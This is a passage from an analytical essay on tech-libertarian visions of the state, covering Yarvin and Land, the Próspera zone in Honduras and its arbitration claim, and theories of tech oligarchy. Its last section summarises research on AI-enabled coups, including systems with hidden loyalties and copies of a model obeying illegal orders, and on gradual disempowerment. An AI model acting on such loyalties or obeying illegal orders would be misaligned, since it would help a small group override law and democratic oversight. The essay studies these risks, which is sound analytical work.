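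The British philosopher Nick Land gave these ideas a name and a wider audience in "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012), a series of online essays. He took up Thiel's sentence about freedom and democracy and condensed Yarvin's scheme into the slogan "No voice, free exit". Yarvin mainly wants order, whereas Land is keener on breaking countries up so that competition between the pieces frees capitalism.

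| Design | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | How a resident leaves | Who can remove the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seastead | Whatever body the residents accept | The seastead, if nearby states let it | Tows the house away | Each seastead decides |
| Network state | A founder, within a smart contract | Software, and local police until recognition | Quits and sells any property | Nobody formally; members can stop following |
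| Neocameral state | A chief executive | The chief executive's forces | Moves to another state | Shareholders, through a board |

Yarvin's case for an unchecked ruler depends on states being small, with a better-run neighbour close by, because the ability to leave easily is supposed to replace the vote. Yet in a 2012 talk he told Americans to get over their "dictator phobia" and proposed retiring all government employees, an idea commentators recalled when the Department of Government Efficiency began cutting staff in 2025. A chief executive of the whole United States would rule more than 300 million people, who would lose the vote even though few other countries would let most of them in.

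### Próspera

The most advanced experiment is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. Honduras's Congress and Supreme Court clashed over its legal basis. According to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a critical account, Congress changed the constitution in 2011 to allow "charter cities", an idea of the American economist Paul Romer. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in October 2012. That December Congress removed four judges who had opposed it, and in January 2013 it passed another amendment creating similar zones under a new name, Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs). The reshaped court upheld them in 2014.

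Honduras Próspera Inc., an American company headed by the Venezuelan-born financier Erick Brimen, won approval for the first zone in December 2017. Tercera Información links the company's funding to Silicon Valley venture funds led by people such as Thiel and Sam Altman. The company expected to earn money by developing land and charging for what it calls governance as a service.

Erick Brimen's *Honduras Próspera* reports that the zone had 2,399 residents in March 2026, only 255 of whom lived there. The others were "e-residents", who can use its legal system from abroad. The zone also had 483 registered companies and a school with 53 pupils. It was still only the size of a small town after eight years, though its total number of residents, including e-residents, had more than doubled in the previous year.

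Próspera rejects the label "private city" and describes the zone as a public local government, similar to a municipality. Honduran criminal law still applies there, but the other rules are made by a council and a Technical Secretary appointed by a Honduran oversight committee. Próspera ZEDE, the zone's official site, lists seven council members: the Technical Secretary, four who represent the company and two who represent property owners, with none representing residents who own no property.

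Residents are eventually supposed to elect five of the council's nine members. New rules need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so those five would still need the support of at least one company appointee to pass any. Residents gain more rights as the population grows. They may nominate the Technical Secretary once there are 1,000 of them, and repeal any rule by direct vote once there are 10,000. Most current residents are e-residents, who are much easier to recruit than physical residents. If the number of physical residents nevertheless multiplied as fast as the overall total did last year, it would reach 1,000 within two years and 10,000 within five.

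Disputes go by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, whose senior judges include retired Arizona judges. The center must settle many cases within sixty days, while the national average in Honduras is about twenty months, by Brimen's figure. This is attractive to businesses, but it is less reassuring to a resident with a complaint against the company, because Próspera lists the center among its affiliates.

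### Repeal, arbitration and a friendlier president

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the law behind them but never finished amending the constitution. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional, as Reuters reported in *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024). The investors say Castro's government had packed the court. Their complaint is weaker because Congress had removed four judges before the earlier ruling in the zones' favour.

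Próspera ZEDE maintains that it keeps all its original powers. In one treaty, Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors in the zones fifty years of legal stability. Another, the CAFTA-DR trade agreement with the United States, entitles American investors to treatment as good as other foreign investors get. The company argues that it is therefore entitled to fifty years of legal stability too.

The company took this argument to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. The Intercept (2024) reported that it wanted more than $10 billion, about a third of Honduras's GDP. That figure still circulates but is out of date. In Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the investors ask the tribunal to restore their rights or award them $1.63 billion, roughly 5 percent of GDP. This is the difference between the $1.69 billion they say their business would have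 been worth and the $63.7 million it is worth now. They also want $1 million for harassment.

Honduras replies that the company never set up the zone lawfully and that the country's essential security interests are at stake. It asked the tribunal to rule on these and other objections first. On 19 March, in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal refused because the objections overlap too much with the rest of the case, which continues.

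Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, has been friendlier to Próspera. Castro had pulled Honduras out of ICSID in 2024; Asfura signed its convention again in March 2026, and ICSID (2026) recorded the ratification on 17 July. Pineda (2026), in the hostile editorial *Próspera*, writes that a minister signed an agreement the same day recognising the zone as a go-between for foreign investors. But in September the zone named its own civil prosecutor. Lopez (2026), in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*, reports that the attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, disputed its right to do so and prepared legal action. *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (El Heraldo, 2026) reports that his office then filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and that the zone asked for talks.

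The zone's fortunes have changed with Honduran elections, though perhaps not with Honduran opinion about it. The investors cite a poll in which only 3 percent of Castro's voters named the zones as a main reason for their vote. The company offers its customers the option to leave, but although it had raised more than $166 million, it couldn't take its own land or legal privileges elsewhere, so it appealed to a trade treaty and an international tribunal. Próspera needs international institutions like these because they bind governments everywhere, which is also why Thiel fears them.

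Brimen's supporters have a fair point about the fifty years. Few people will build a port in a poor country if the next president can cancel the terms, so a government needs to make binding promises to attract them. But Honduran voters might then have to wait until the 2060s to regain control of the zone, or pay to get it back sooner.

American promoters now hope the United States will be a more dependable host. In March 2023 Donald Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. In 2025 a lobbying group with ties to Próspera pressed his officials for zones with lighter federal regulation. The US government is much better able to protect a new city than Honduras is. But Congress could later revoke any privileges it granted the city, and an American developer couldn't bring a CAFTA-DR claim against its own government.

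### Does the right to leave restrain a ruler?

Friedman and Yarvin both expect a ruler who can lose residents to treat them well. How well depends on how many residents would leave if they were treated badly. Suppose a company runs a town of 1,000 people who each pay $5,000 a year, and it raises the charge to $8,000. If 200 people leave, its revenue rises from $5 million to $6.4 million. Revenue falls only if more than 375 leave. The company can earn even more if it can tell which residents would leave, give them a discount and charge everyone else more.

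Próspera already offers a special tax deal to mobile people. According to IMI Daily's *All You Need to Know About Próspera's New $5,000 Lump-Sum Tax Program*, digital nomads who have left their home country's tax system can pay $5,000 a year in place of all income tax, and need to visit for only seven days. At the zone's ordinary rate of 5 percent, a person would have to earn $100,000 to owe that much. So competition lowers taxes for people who can live anywhere, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted. Próspera also protects local workers by requiring employers to pay at least 10 percent more than the national minimum wage, plus benefits.

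Older company towns give a better idea of what happens to workers. In Pullman, Illinois, the railway-carriage maker George Pullman owned the houses as well as the factory, and anyone could leave. When a depression began in 1893, he cut wages by about a quarter but didn't lower rents. Few firms elsewhere were hiring, so moving was little help, and in 1894 the workers went on strike. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the town. Leaving was hardest when the workers most needed to leave, and the remedy came from protest and from a court the company didn't control.

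The American South is a larger test. About six million black Americans left it between 1910 and 1970. Some employers and counties offered better wages or schools to keep them, so leaving had an effect. But segregation survived half a century of departures, and it took protest, court rulings and federal laws to end it.

Even people who want to move often don't. Friedman reported in 2009 that 9,000 libertarians had signed up to move to New Hampshire under the Free State Project and that 700 had gone. The other 8,300 hadn't broken their pledge, because it didn't take effect until 20,000 people had signed. Still, most hadn't moved, even though they had volunteered to and the move was within one country and required no visa.

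People who leave also need somewhere that will admit them. Próspera checks applicants' criminal records, and a network state would look for people who share its beliefs. A child, a frail parent or someone with an old conviction may be entitled to leave but unable to find a place that will take them.

A zone's decisions also affect people who never joined it, such as the residents of Crawfish Rock, a fishing village next to Próspera. Perdomo's investigation, *ZEDE Próspera*, found that the zone had taken in about 3 percent of the island. "One cent doesn't stand a chance against a dollar," a 74-year-old fisherman told Perdomo. The villagers have no seat on the zone's council. The company says it has brought them running water and English classes, and that 40 percent of the community depends on the zone. If so, many of them would struggle without it.

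Defenders answer that every resident of Próspera agreed to its rules in writing, unlike the citizens of ordinary states. The zone accepts land only from owners who volunteer it, and only where fewer than 35 people live per square kilometre. This is a good answer to the charge of conquest. Friedman's best argument is more modest. He points out that nobody has to move to an experimental city, a failure harms few people, and other governments can copy a success. This justifies allowing experiments, but not taking away the vote. Próspera's own designers evidently don't think being free to leave is enough, because they promise residents referendums once the zone has enough residents, in what the law professor Tom Bell calls "corrective democracy".

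Yarvin would reply that a profit-seeking ruler would not want to abuse residents, because news of the abuse would lower the state's share price. That may be true of a ruler who needs newcomers and plans to stay, but residents would have less protection from one who lives on oil revenue or decides it is cheaper to stop them from leaving. East Germany's government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after roughly three million people had left.

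Honduran law makes it a crime to stop residents of Próspera from leaving, and the police outside the zone don't work for the company that runs it. If a zone, a seastead or one of Yarvin's states won full sovereignty, its residents would lose that protection and could leave only as long as the ruler allowed it.

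## Three accounts of what powerful technologists want from the state

Very few founders or investors have tried to start a country. Most got rich inside large states and will probably stay there, so what they want those states to become matters more than any plan for a floating city. Some observers think these founders and investors want a weaker state that leaves them alone. Others think they want to keep the state and make it serve them. Some technologists say the state is already too weak, at least in defence, and that their industry should help rebuild it.

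### A weaker state: Winters on the defence of wealth

Suppose a founder owns shares worth $10 billion and would owe $100 million a year under a proposed 1 percent tax on large fortunes. If private schools, doctors and round-the-clock guards for her family cost $10 million a year, she would be far better off with a government that taxed less and provided less. She also gains if regulators have too few staff to delay her products or stop her from buying a rival. She doesn't have to be a libertarian to see these benefits, so the argument covers rich people with very different beliefs.

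The political scientist Jeffrey Winters built a general theory on this motive in his book *Oligarchy* (2011). He uses "oligarch" for anyone with a fortune large enough to defend through politics. His publisher, Cambridge University Press, summarizes the claim as "The existential motive of all oligarchs is wealth defense." In Winters's terms, a factory owner acts as a capitalist when building a second factory and as an oligarch when paying for a campaign against inheritance tax.

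Winters sorts oligarchies largely by who supplies the force that protects large fortunes, and Balkinization's *Winters on Oligarchy* (2011) gives examples. Warring oligarchs have their own fighters, like the families who fought over timber and mines in Appalachia. Ruling oligarchs are also armed but govern together under a code, as Mafia dons do until they fall out. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one ruler commands the force and protects everyone else's fortune. Suharto did this in Indonesia until his children's looting drove the rich to desert him. In a civil oligarchy, such as the United States when Winters wrote, the rich have given up force and rely on the law to protect their fortunes.

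Oligarchs need different things from a government when they rely on the law to protect their property. As Winters explains in *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011), they once had to spend part of every new fortune on castles and militias. The modern state took over that defense, and they disarmed in return for secure property rights, which left taxation as the main threat to their wealth.

In *The Blind Spot* (2026), Winters calls the lawyers, accountants and wealth managers who deal with that threat the "wealth defense industry". According to the review in Prospect, they hide money in structures too complex to audit, lobby for financial secrecy and place tax lawyers in key government departments. In 1973 Richard Jaffe, an investigator at the US tax agency (IRS), was looking for criminals' money when he obtained a Bahamas bank's secret client list, which included some very prominent Americans.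 The new head of the IRS, the tax lawyer Donald Alexander, cut the agency's intelligence budget and went after the investigators. In less than four years he stopped all but one of the 483 criminal tax cases then in preparation. Winters told Democracy Now! about a newer example. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to register their real owners, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted 99.9 percent of them.

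Winters sometimes overstates the case. In PBS's *How Oligarchs Dominate Our Democracies* (2026), he said that average citizens cheat on their taxes "at about a 1% level" and oligarchs at 55 percent. Those numbers match IRS estimates for types of income, not groups of people. Taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of wages and about 55 percent of income that no employer or bank reports to the agency. Plumbers and farmers earn a lot of this second type of income.

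The theory also gives the founder less reason to want a weak state than it first seems to. Her $10 billion is a set of legal claims. Unlike a castle, which a medieval lord could hold with his own men, shares can be held only if a court recognises the claim to them. So she should want a state that is bad at taxing her and very good at protecting property. Such a state may be hard to get, since Hanson and Sigman found that the abilities to tax, coerce and administer are closely linked.

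If technologists want a weaker state, they will pay for campaigns against taxes and regulators, support cuts to the tax office and move assets abroad. Thiel's complaint about tax treaties and financial surveillance fits this account well. Sustained lobbying for a bigger government would count against it, as would large political spending that has little to do with protecting a fortune. The account looks weakest on the second point. Hägel (2012) objected in *Billionaires* that focusing on wealth defence alone may underestimate what the very rich can do. Silvio Berlusconi used a media fortune to become prime minister of Italy, and Elon Musk wants to settle Mars. Lower taxes would help with either project, but neither man needed his project to stay rich.

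### A state rebuilt around its suppliers: Cohen

Winters thinks today's technology billionaires are only the most visible part of an old structure, and that the famous names will be different in twenty years. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), the law professor Julie Cohen thinks these billionaires are something new. She uses Winters's definition of an oligarch and calls them "tech oligarchs", but argues that they want to remake the state as well as keep it away from their money.

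Her argument starts with how founders use shares to keep control. When a company sells stock to the public, its founders normally accept more oversight in exchange for more capital. Many technology founders have avoided that oversight by creating two classes of stock. Suppose the public holds 100 million shares with one vote each and the founder holds 20 million with ten votes each. He owns a sixth of the company but casts two-thirds of the votes, so the other shareholders can't remove him. Google and Facebook went public with two classes of stock, and Palantir's three founders own a special class that guarantees them 49.99 percent of the votes. SpaceX was still private when Cohen wrote, but a similar structure left Musk in control. Hendrix (2026), in *Contemplating 'Muskism' and the Age of Trillionaires*, reported that SpaceX planned to go public that June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.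 By the reported figures, the public would get about 4 percent of the company.

American law adds to the founders' freedom. When a company breaks a civil regulation, the company, not its chief executive, usually pays the fine. A federal statute also protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Cohen concludes that at these companies "corporate choices are personal choices". This describes Meta much better than it describes some other companies on her list. Hired managers run Microsoft and Apple, and Jeff Bezos owns less than a tenth of Amazon. Cohen treats Apple as an exception and says that founders can dominate without two classes of stock, but the less one person controls a company, the more it resembles an ordinary powerful corporation.

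The next step in the argument is that the companies own the systems that store the files of government agencies and universities, carry much of the world's public debate and collect data on everyone who uses them. While a railway owner could overcharge farmers along the line, a platform owner can change the terms for billions of people at once and see how they respond. Cohen writes that these men can "tank economies, sway elections, and sow chaos", though she gives no example of one who has tanked an economy.

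Cohen argues that these technologists still need the state, even if they would like to be rid of it. For such people, she writes, it is "both hateful and necessary". Many of them sell to it, especially to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and only a rich state can pay. Their investments depend on it too. She compares wealthy investors who work around the edges of regulated markets to poachers near a game preserve, who do well because the rules make the animals' movements predictable.

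Cohen's account of cryptocurrency shows how someone can attack the state while depending on it. Cryptocurrency was supposed to be money that no government controlled. But investors could make large profits only if the coins were bought by ordinary people, who wanted to use an app rather than manage cryptographic keys. Companies backed by venture capital supplied the apps, wallets and exchanges, and their owners could charge fees for using them. The owners also wanted profits they could measure in dollars, so they had reason to keep the dollar sound. The clearest example of this dependence is the stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. In July 2025 Congress passed a law that lets approved companies other than banks issue stablecoins.

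Governments can also enforce the law through these companies, as prosecutors discovered with e-gold. Regulators have made exchanges identify their customers, and investigators trace criminals through records of their transactions. Cohen describes the state as "down, but not out". She argues that technologists do not want to destroy it, because they earn more from owning the services that charge people to use a dollar system than they would from replacing the dollar.

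Cohen reads the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, similarly. Under Musk it fired staff and ended programmes from January 2025, and most commentators treated it as an extreme attempt to shrink the government. She puts more weight on its access to the computer systems that agencies use to pay bills and keep personal records. A later president can hire new staff, but recovering control is harder if the experienced officials have left, private companies own the software and AI agents do the work. She connects this to Yarvin's plan for a chief executive with unchecked power, and argues that DOGE's main purpose was to make the government easier for a few very rich men to direct.

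Cohen has weaker evidence for the purpose than for the access. Mass firings and merged databases would also suit a president who wanted more control for himself, or officials who sincerely thought the government wasteful. She can't say who would end up in charge. She thinks Musk hoped to be the dominant oligarch, but he and Trump fell out in June 2025. She also describes at length his rivalries with Altman, Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, so these men may not share a plan.

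She also says they share a faith in effective altruism and in longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate present choices. She counts Thiel among those who shaped it, yet he attacked effective altruism in his Nashville lectures. Cohen calls her account "speculative", which seems right for its claims about motive, though the parts about shares, contracts and fees don't depend on anyone's philosophy.

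### Democracy as the target, and government as the customer

The British sociologists Gane and Burrows (2026) offer a simpler explanation of how a person can denounce the state and sell to it. In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, they argue that the network around Thiel, Yarvin and Land opposes "not government as such but democratic accountability over it". On this view, Thiel's 2009 essay doesn't conflict with Palantir's government contracts. A contract gives a private company a share of public authority, and voters can't easily inspect the software or vote it out. Gane and Burrows compare this with neoliberalism, whose advocates, in their account, called for limited government while selectively expanding state power.

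They acknowledge that they only trace affinities. They document ideas these people share and show that later events are consistent with those ideas, but they say they do not prove that the ideas caused the events. This concession is important because Palantir would probably want government contracts even if Thiel had never read *The Sovereign Individual*. It is also hard to reconcile with their description of the three men as "architects of a program that seeks to dismantle democratic institutions", which implies that the men planned the program and saw it carried out. Affinities can't show that.

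In *Muskism* (2026), the historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff ask what kind of society Musk's businesses would make. The title is modeled on Fordism, the name for an economy that paired mass production with mass consumption. In Boston University's *Quinn Slobodian on Understanding Muskism and the Politics of Tech Power*, Slobodian explains that Ford made cars but Fordism "made a whole social world", including collective bargaining and the welfare state. According to Chicago Booth's *How ‘Muskism’ Is Changing American Capitalism*, he and Tarnoff present Muskism as a pattern in what Musk does and says, not as a doctrine he has written down.

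The core of the pattern is "state symbiosis". ECGI's *How Muskism Is Changing American Capitalism* summarises Slobodian's view that Silicon Valley's billionaires want to make the government a dependent client, so that private companies can take over critical public functions without democratic constraints. The companies then sell the government what it used to do for itself. ECPS's *Prof. Slobodian* lists rocket launches, satellite connections and AI tools for administration as examples, and says Slobodian calls this business "sovereignty as a service".

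The earlier calculation about the investor who might emigrate also applies when the government is the customer. Suppose a ministry uses one company's satellite network. A rival offers the same service for $50 million a year, but switching would cost $30 million a year in new equipment and delays. The company can charge up to $80 million a year before the ministry leaves, and a supplier that understands this will try to make switching more expensive. If no rival exists, the only limit is what the ministry would lose by doing without satellites.

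However, the dependence can be mutual. During their quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft carrying crews to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The government needed the capsule, and Musk had billions of dollars in contracts to lose. Musk may also be unrepresentative of his industry. Governments need rockets and satellites far more than they need Facebook, so the description of the state as a dependent client fits SpaceX and Palantir better than Meta.

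Cohen, Gane and Burrows, and Slobodian and Tarnoff would expect technologists to seek public contracts, resist courts and inspectors who can overrule them, and oppose rules that make it easy for an agency to change supplier. They would not expect technologists to attack the patent office or the dollar. This account would be less plausible if technologists campaigned to end the programmes that pay them, or asked for independent inspectors with real power over their products.

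### The libertarian answer on private power

Cohen repeats a long-standing criticism that libertarians worry about the state and overlook private power. Techno-libertarians have several answers. One is that a company, however large, can't tax or imprison anyone, and that a person who dislikes Facebook can close her account but can't opt out of policing. Another is that large technology companies are useful because they are strong enough to refuse a government. Cohen cites scholars who defend the companies for resisting demands to censor or spy on users, and who fear that closer regulation of online speech would lead towards authoritarian rule.

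Their best answer is Nozick's argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rich people turn money into power over others mainly by capturing a state that has favours to give. A minimal state has few favours to give, so it is the least attractive to capture. Cohen's own evidence supports this argument more than she acknowledges. The fortunes she describes rest partly on defence contracts, legal immunities and a regulated financial system, so a libertarian could reply that her evidence is a case against big government.

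The reply about closing an account is weaker. It works for a social network that people use for fun, but a small business whose customers all arrive through one search engine has no alternative. That objection doesn't affect Nozick's argument, but his argument covers only power that a founder gets from the state. For example, ending Palantir's contracts would not reduce Zuckerberg's share of the votes at Meta or shut down any data centres.

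### A stronger state: Karp and Zamiska

Alexander Karp, who runs Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, think Silicon Valley has too little to do with the government. They made this case in *The Technological Republic* (February 2025), which topped the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to Stanford Law School's *In Print*.

Karp and Zamiska begin with the history of government funding that Barbrook and Cameron used against the entrepreneurs of the 1990s. *America's Discontent with Democracy* (Dessauer, 2025) adds GPS, search engines and self-driving cars to the technologies that this partnership between government and industry helped to create. Karp and Zamiska complain that talented engineers now spend their careers on dating apps and shopping sites. UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) quotes their charge that companies build things "simply because they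 can, untethered from a more fundamental purpose". Google's withdrawal from an American military project in 2018 angered them, as it did Thiel in 2019. Quillette (2025) opens its review of their book with that withdrawal.

Their reason for urgency is military. According to Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska argue that AI is starting to replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence, and that America's rivals are racing ahead while its best engineers work on conveniences such as food delivery. They want technology companies to work with the armed forces again and the government to launch a "new Manhattan Project" for military AI. The original, which built the atomic bomb, was a government programme under an army general, and running another would require the technical competence that Thiel thought Washington had lost.

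Self-interest is enough to support this case. A founder with $10 billion in shares needs courts to protect them, and those courts depend on an army that can keep out foreign powers. If the army can't do its job without software, she has reason to make sure it gets the best software. Libertarians of Nozick's kind could agree, since a stronger state in Karp and Zamiska's sense could still be a smaller one, with more military technology and less spending on programs such as pensions.

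Palantir also has an obvious commercial interest in the argument, because it sells the sort of thing that Karp and Zamiska want the government to buy. That doesn't make the argument wrong. The American Conservative describes a wider campaign around the book, in which the company's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, published eighteen "theses" on reforming how the Pentagon buys weapons and the company set up a foundation to promote national security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Alex Karp's Technopolitik* (2025) treats the book as a sign of discontent among founders beyond Palantir, who remember that their predecessors built spaceships.

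Slobodian and Cohen would answer that a state that depends on a company for its power is not strong. If only Palantir's engineers understand the army's targeting software, the army can do more than before, but only while the company cooperates. Karp and Zamiska could reply that governments have always bought weapons from private companies and still decided when to fire them. Either side can be right, depending on whether the government could replace the supplier. An army that only subscribes to the software does not gain capacity in the same way as one that owns its data and employs people who understand the system.

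If Karp and Zamiska speak for their peers, technologists will lobby for defence spending that goes to their rivals, support limits on exports to hostile countries even when the limits reduce their own sales, and accept the taxes that a large military requires. If technologists support only the policies that help their own sales, that would be evidence against Karp and Zamiska speaking for them.

### Choices that would tell the accounts apart

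Much of what technologists do fits more than one account. A large Pentagon contract, for example, suits both a technologist who wants a strong army and one who wants the government as a dependent customer. Other choices are more informative because the accounts make different predictions about them.

| Issue | If they want a weaker state | If they want a state that serves them | If they want a stronger state |
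|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of the tax office | Cut it | Cut audits of the rich but keep the revenue coming in | Protect it, because it pays for defence |
| Defence budget | Cut it, or at least not raise it | Raise it if their companies get the money | Raise it even if their rivals get the money |
| Rules that let agencies change supplier easily | Little interest | Oppose them | Support them |
| The dollar | Replace it with private money | Issue private tokens backed by it | Defend it, partly because it makes sanctions work |
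| Independent courts | Limit them to property, contracts and crime | Keep the ones that protect property and weaken the ones that check officials and suppliers | No clear prediction |

Karp and Zamiska don't address the courts, which is a real gap in their position because a state can become better at fighting wars while its judges lose the power to restrain it.

One person can also want different things from the state at different times. Thiel wanted private money in 1998 and called on the FBI and the CIA to question Google in 2019, and his company has sold software to the government for most of the years between. Selling to the government is, by itself, weak evidence of what a technologist wants it to become. A libertarian who thinks roads should be private still drives on public ones, and he may likewise sell software to the Pentagon while thinking the state should be smaller. Lobbying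 Congress to buy more of that software would be stronger evidence.

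## The case that AI could let a small group rule

Powerful technologists still need other people to make the state work, whatever they want from it. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials do the paperwork, and workers produce something to tax. Several researchers now argue that AI could do so much of this work that a small group could rule without most people's cooperation. They start from premises close to those of *The Sovereign Individual* but reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

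### The people who can refuse

In March 1920 the German nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp took over Berlin with a few thousand rebel troops. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to pay him, and a general strike cut off water, power and transport. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 the plotters who had detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a special-forces unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

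Refusing orders doesn't always stop a ruler. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government found other commanders, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more. A ruler can replace one reluctant general much more easily than a whole civil service.

Companies also depend on their staff's cooperation. Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, because its staff protested. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone running something that large has to persuade the staff that the work is at least acceptable. An executive with an AI workforce would have to persuade far fewer people. Copies of one model would also tend to behave alike, so they would probably all obey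 an illegal order unless the developer had trained the model to refuse it.

### Taking power deliberately

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who set out to seize power. Tom Davidson is a different person from James Dale Davidson, who co-wrote *The Sovereign Individual*. Episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), an interview about the paper, introduces Tom Davidson as a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy.

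The paper's general argument is that coups have needed many willing helpers and that AI could replace them. The danger grows if armies and agencies use AI that obeys one person instead of the law, if a developer builds a hidden loyalty into a system, or if only a few people have access to the strongest models. The person who benefits could be a president, a general or the head of an AI company.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. But those democracies all depended on human soldiers and officials, so their record is less reassuring if AI could replace those people. A plotter could replace them with AI only after an army had automated much of its work, though, and armies can choose what to automate and who has to approve an order. Controlling one government would also be far from controlling the world, since no country today produces more than a quarter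 of global GDP.

### Governments that don't need taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason and weaken the second, even if nobody plotted to seize power.

Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education, which raises her lifetime earnings by $600,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, and ignoring interest, the government gets back $180,000. If competition from AI halves the gain in earnings, it gets back only $90,000 and loses $60,000 on each child. Voters may still insist on good schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine make this argument in reply to people who say that parents will always want human teachers.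 They agree that the demand would remain, but doubt that anyone with money would pay for it.

Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which live mostly on income from a resource such as oil. They would see a warning sign if taxes on AI companies and the firms around them grew to a share of government revenue like oil's in Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi Arabia (75 percent). By comparison, corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022.

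But oil states don't all treat their people alike. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Child and infant mortality are slightly different measures, but the gap between the countries is far too wide to be explained by that. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for a tax on AI use, but overlooks these differences between oil states when it claims that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

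Eibl and Hertog think rulers set welfare spending partly according to the threats they see to their rule. This helps Drago and Laine's case, because if Oman's sultan built clinics partly for fear of rebellion, a ruler whose AI could detect and stop any rebellion would have less reason to build them. Norway is a better counterexample than Oman, since it was a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one. But most of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, so it doesn't show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

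Pensioners come closer to such a test. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost anyone else, largely because they vote. This suggests that the vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Drago and Laine could reply that pensioners benefit from a system that younger workers and soldiers sustain, and that nobody knows whether elections would survive if the whole population were in the same position. Elections might also continue without deciding much. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar described a scenario in which voters grow richer and choose whoever offers them the most, while a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment out of public view.

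### Losing control without a plot

Drago and Laine expect the people who control AI to gain from this, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that even those people could lose control. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work, which has kept them from drifting too far from what people need. They suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

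In the United States, wages and other pay for labour make up about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI replaces most workers, both the pay and the spending it supports will fall. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the loss could spread from there:

1. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so.
2. AI companies grow rich and use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
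3. The government comes to rely on their taxes and has less reason to listen to citizens.
4. It automates its own offices, police and army, partly because rival countries are doing the same.
5. Politicians still vote on bills, but AI systems draft them, explain what existing law means and carry out the result.

Each of these decisions could be sensible for whoever makes it. A manager who keeps human staff on principle loses business, and a general who insists on human pilots may lose a war. On this view, it wouldn't help enough for each AI system to do what its owner wants, because the owners are under competitive pressure too.

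Tom Davidson disagreed in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he called very rough. He argued that if people own the AI systems, people will receive the income, though most of it may go to a few of them. Truthful AI advisers would warn the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies that they were about to lose control. Those leaders number only in the dozens, so they should be able to agree on how to prevent it. He guessed that extreme concentration of power among humans is about ten times more likely than a future in which well-behaved AI still leaves every human powerless.

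The two sides differ mainly over competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect anyone who slows down to lose out, whereas Tom Davidson expects the competitors to reach a deal. His best reason for thinking the leaders would keep control is that there would be so few of them, which should not reassure people outside that group.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) supports the fear that rulers could lose control as well. It argues that whoever summarises the reports and drafts the options ends up making the decisions, as imperial secretaries once did for emperors, and that AI is about to take over the secretaries' job. Its example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients demands for money many of them didn't owe. In the paper's account, the system kept complaints from reaching the cabinet. But the royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 also blamed ministers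 and officials who had failed to deal with doubts about its legality. People did much of the filtering, and the system calculated the debts by little more than averaging a year's income.

Robodebt fits the findings of *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) better. This study compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found features that help authoritarian rule, such as merged databases and weak oversight, in democracies as well as autocracies. The systems didn't have to be advanced or even very accurate. Officials can therefore stop being accountable to the public long before AI replaces most workers, though that falls far short of rule by a small group.

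### Private government by default

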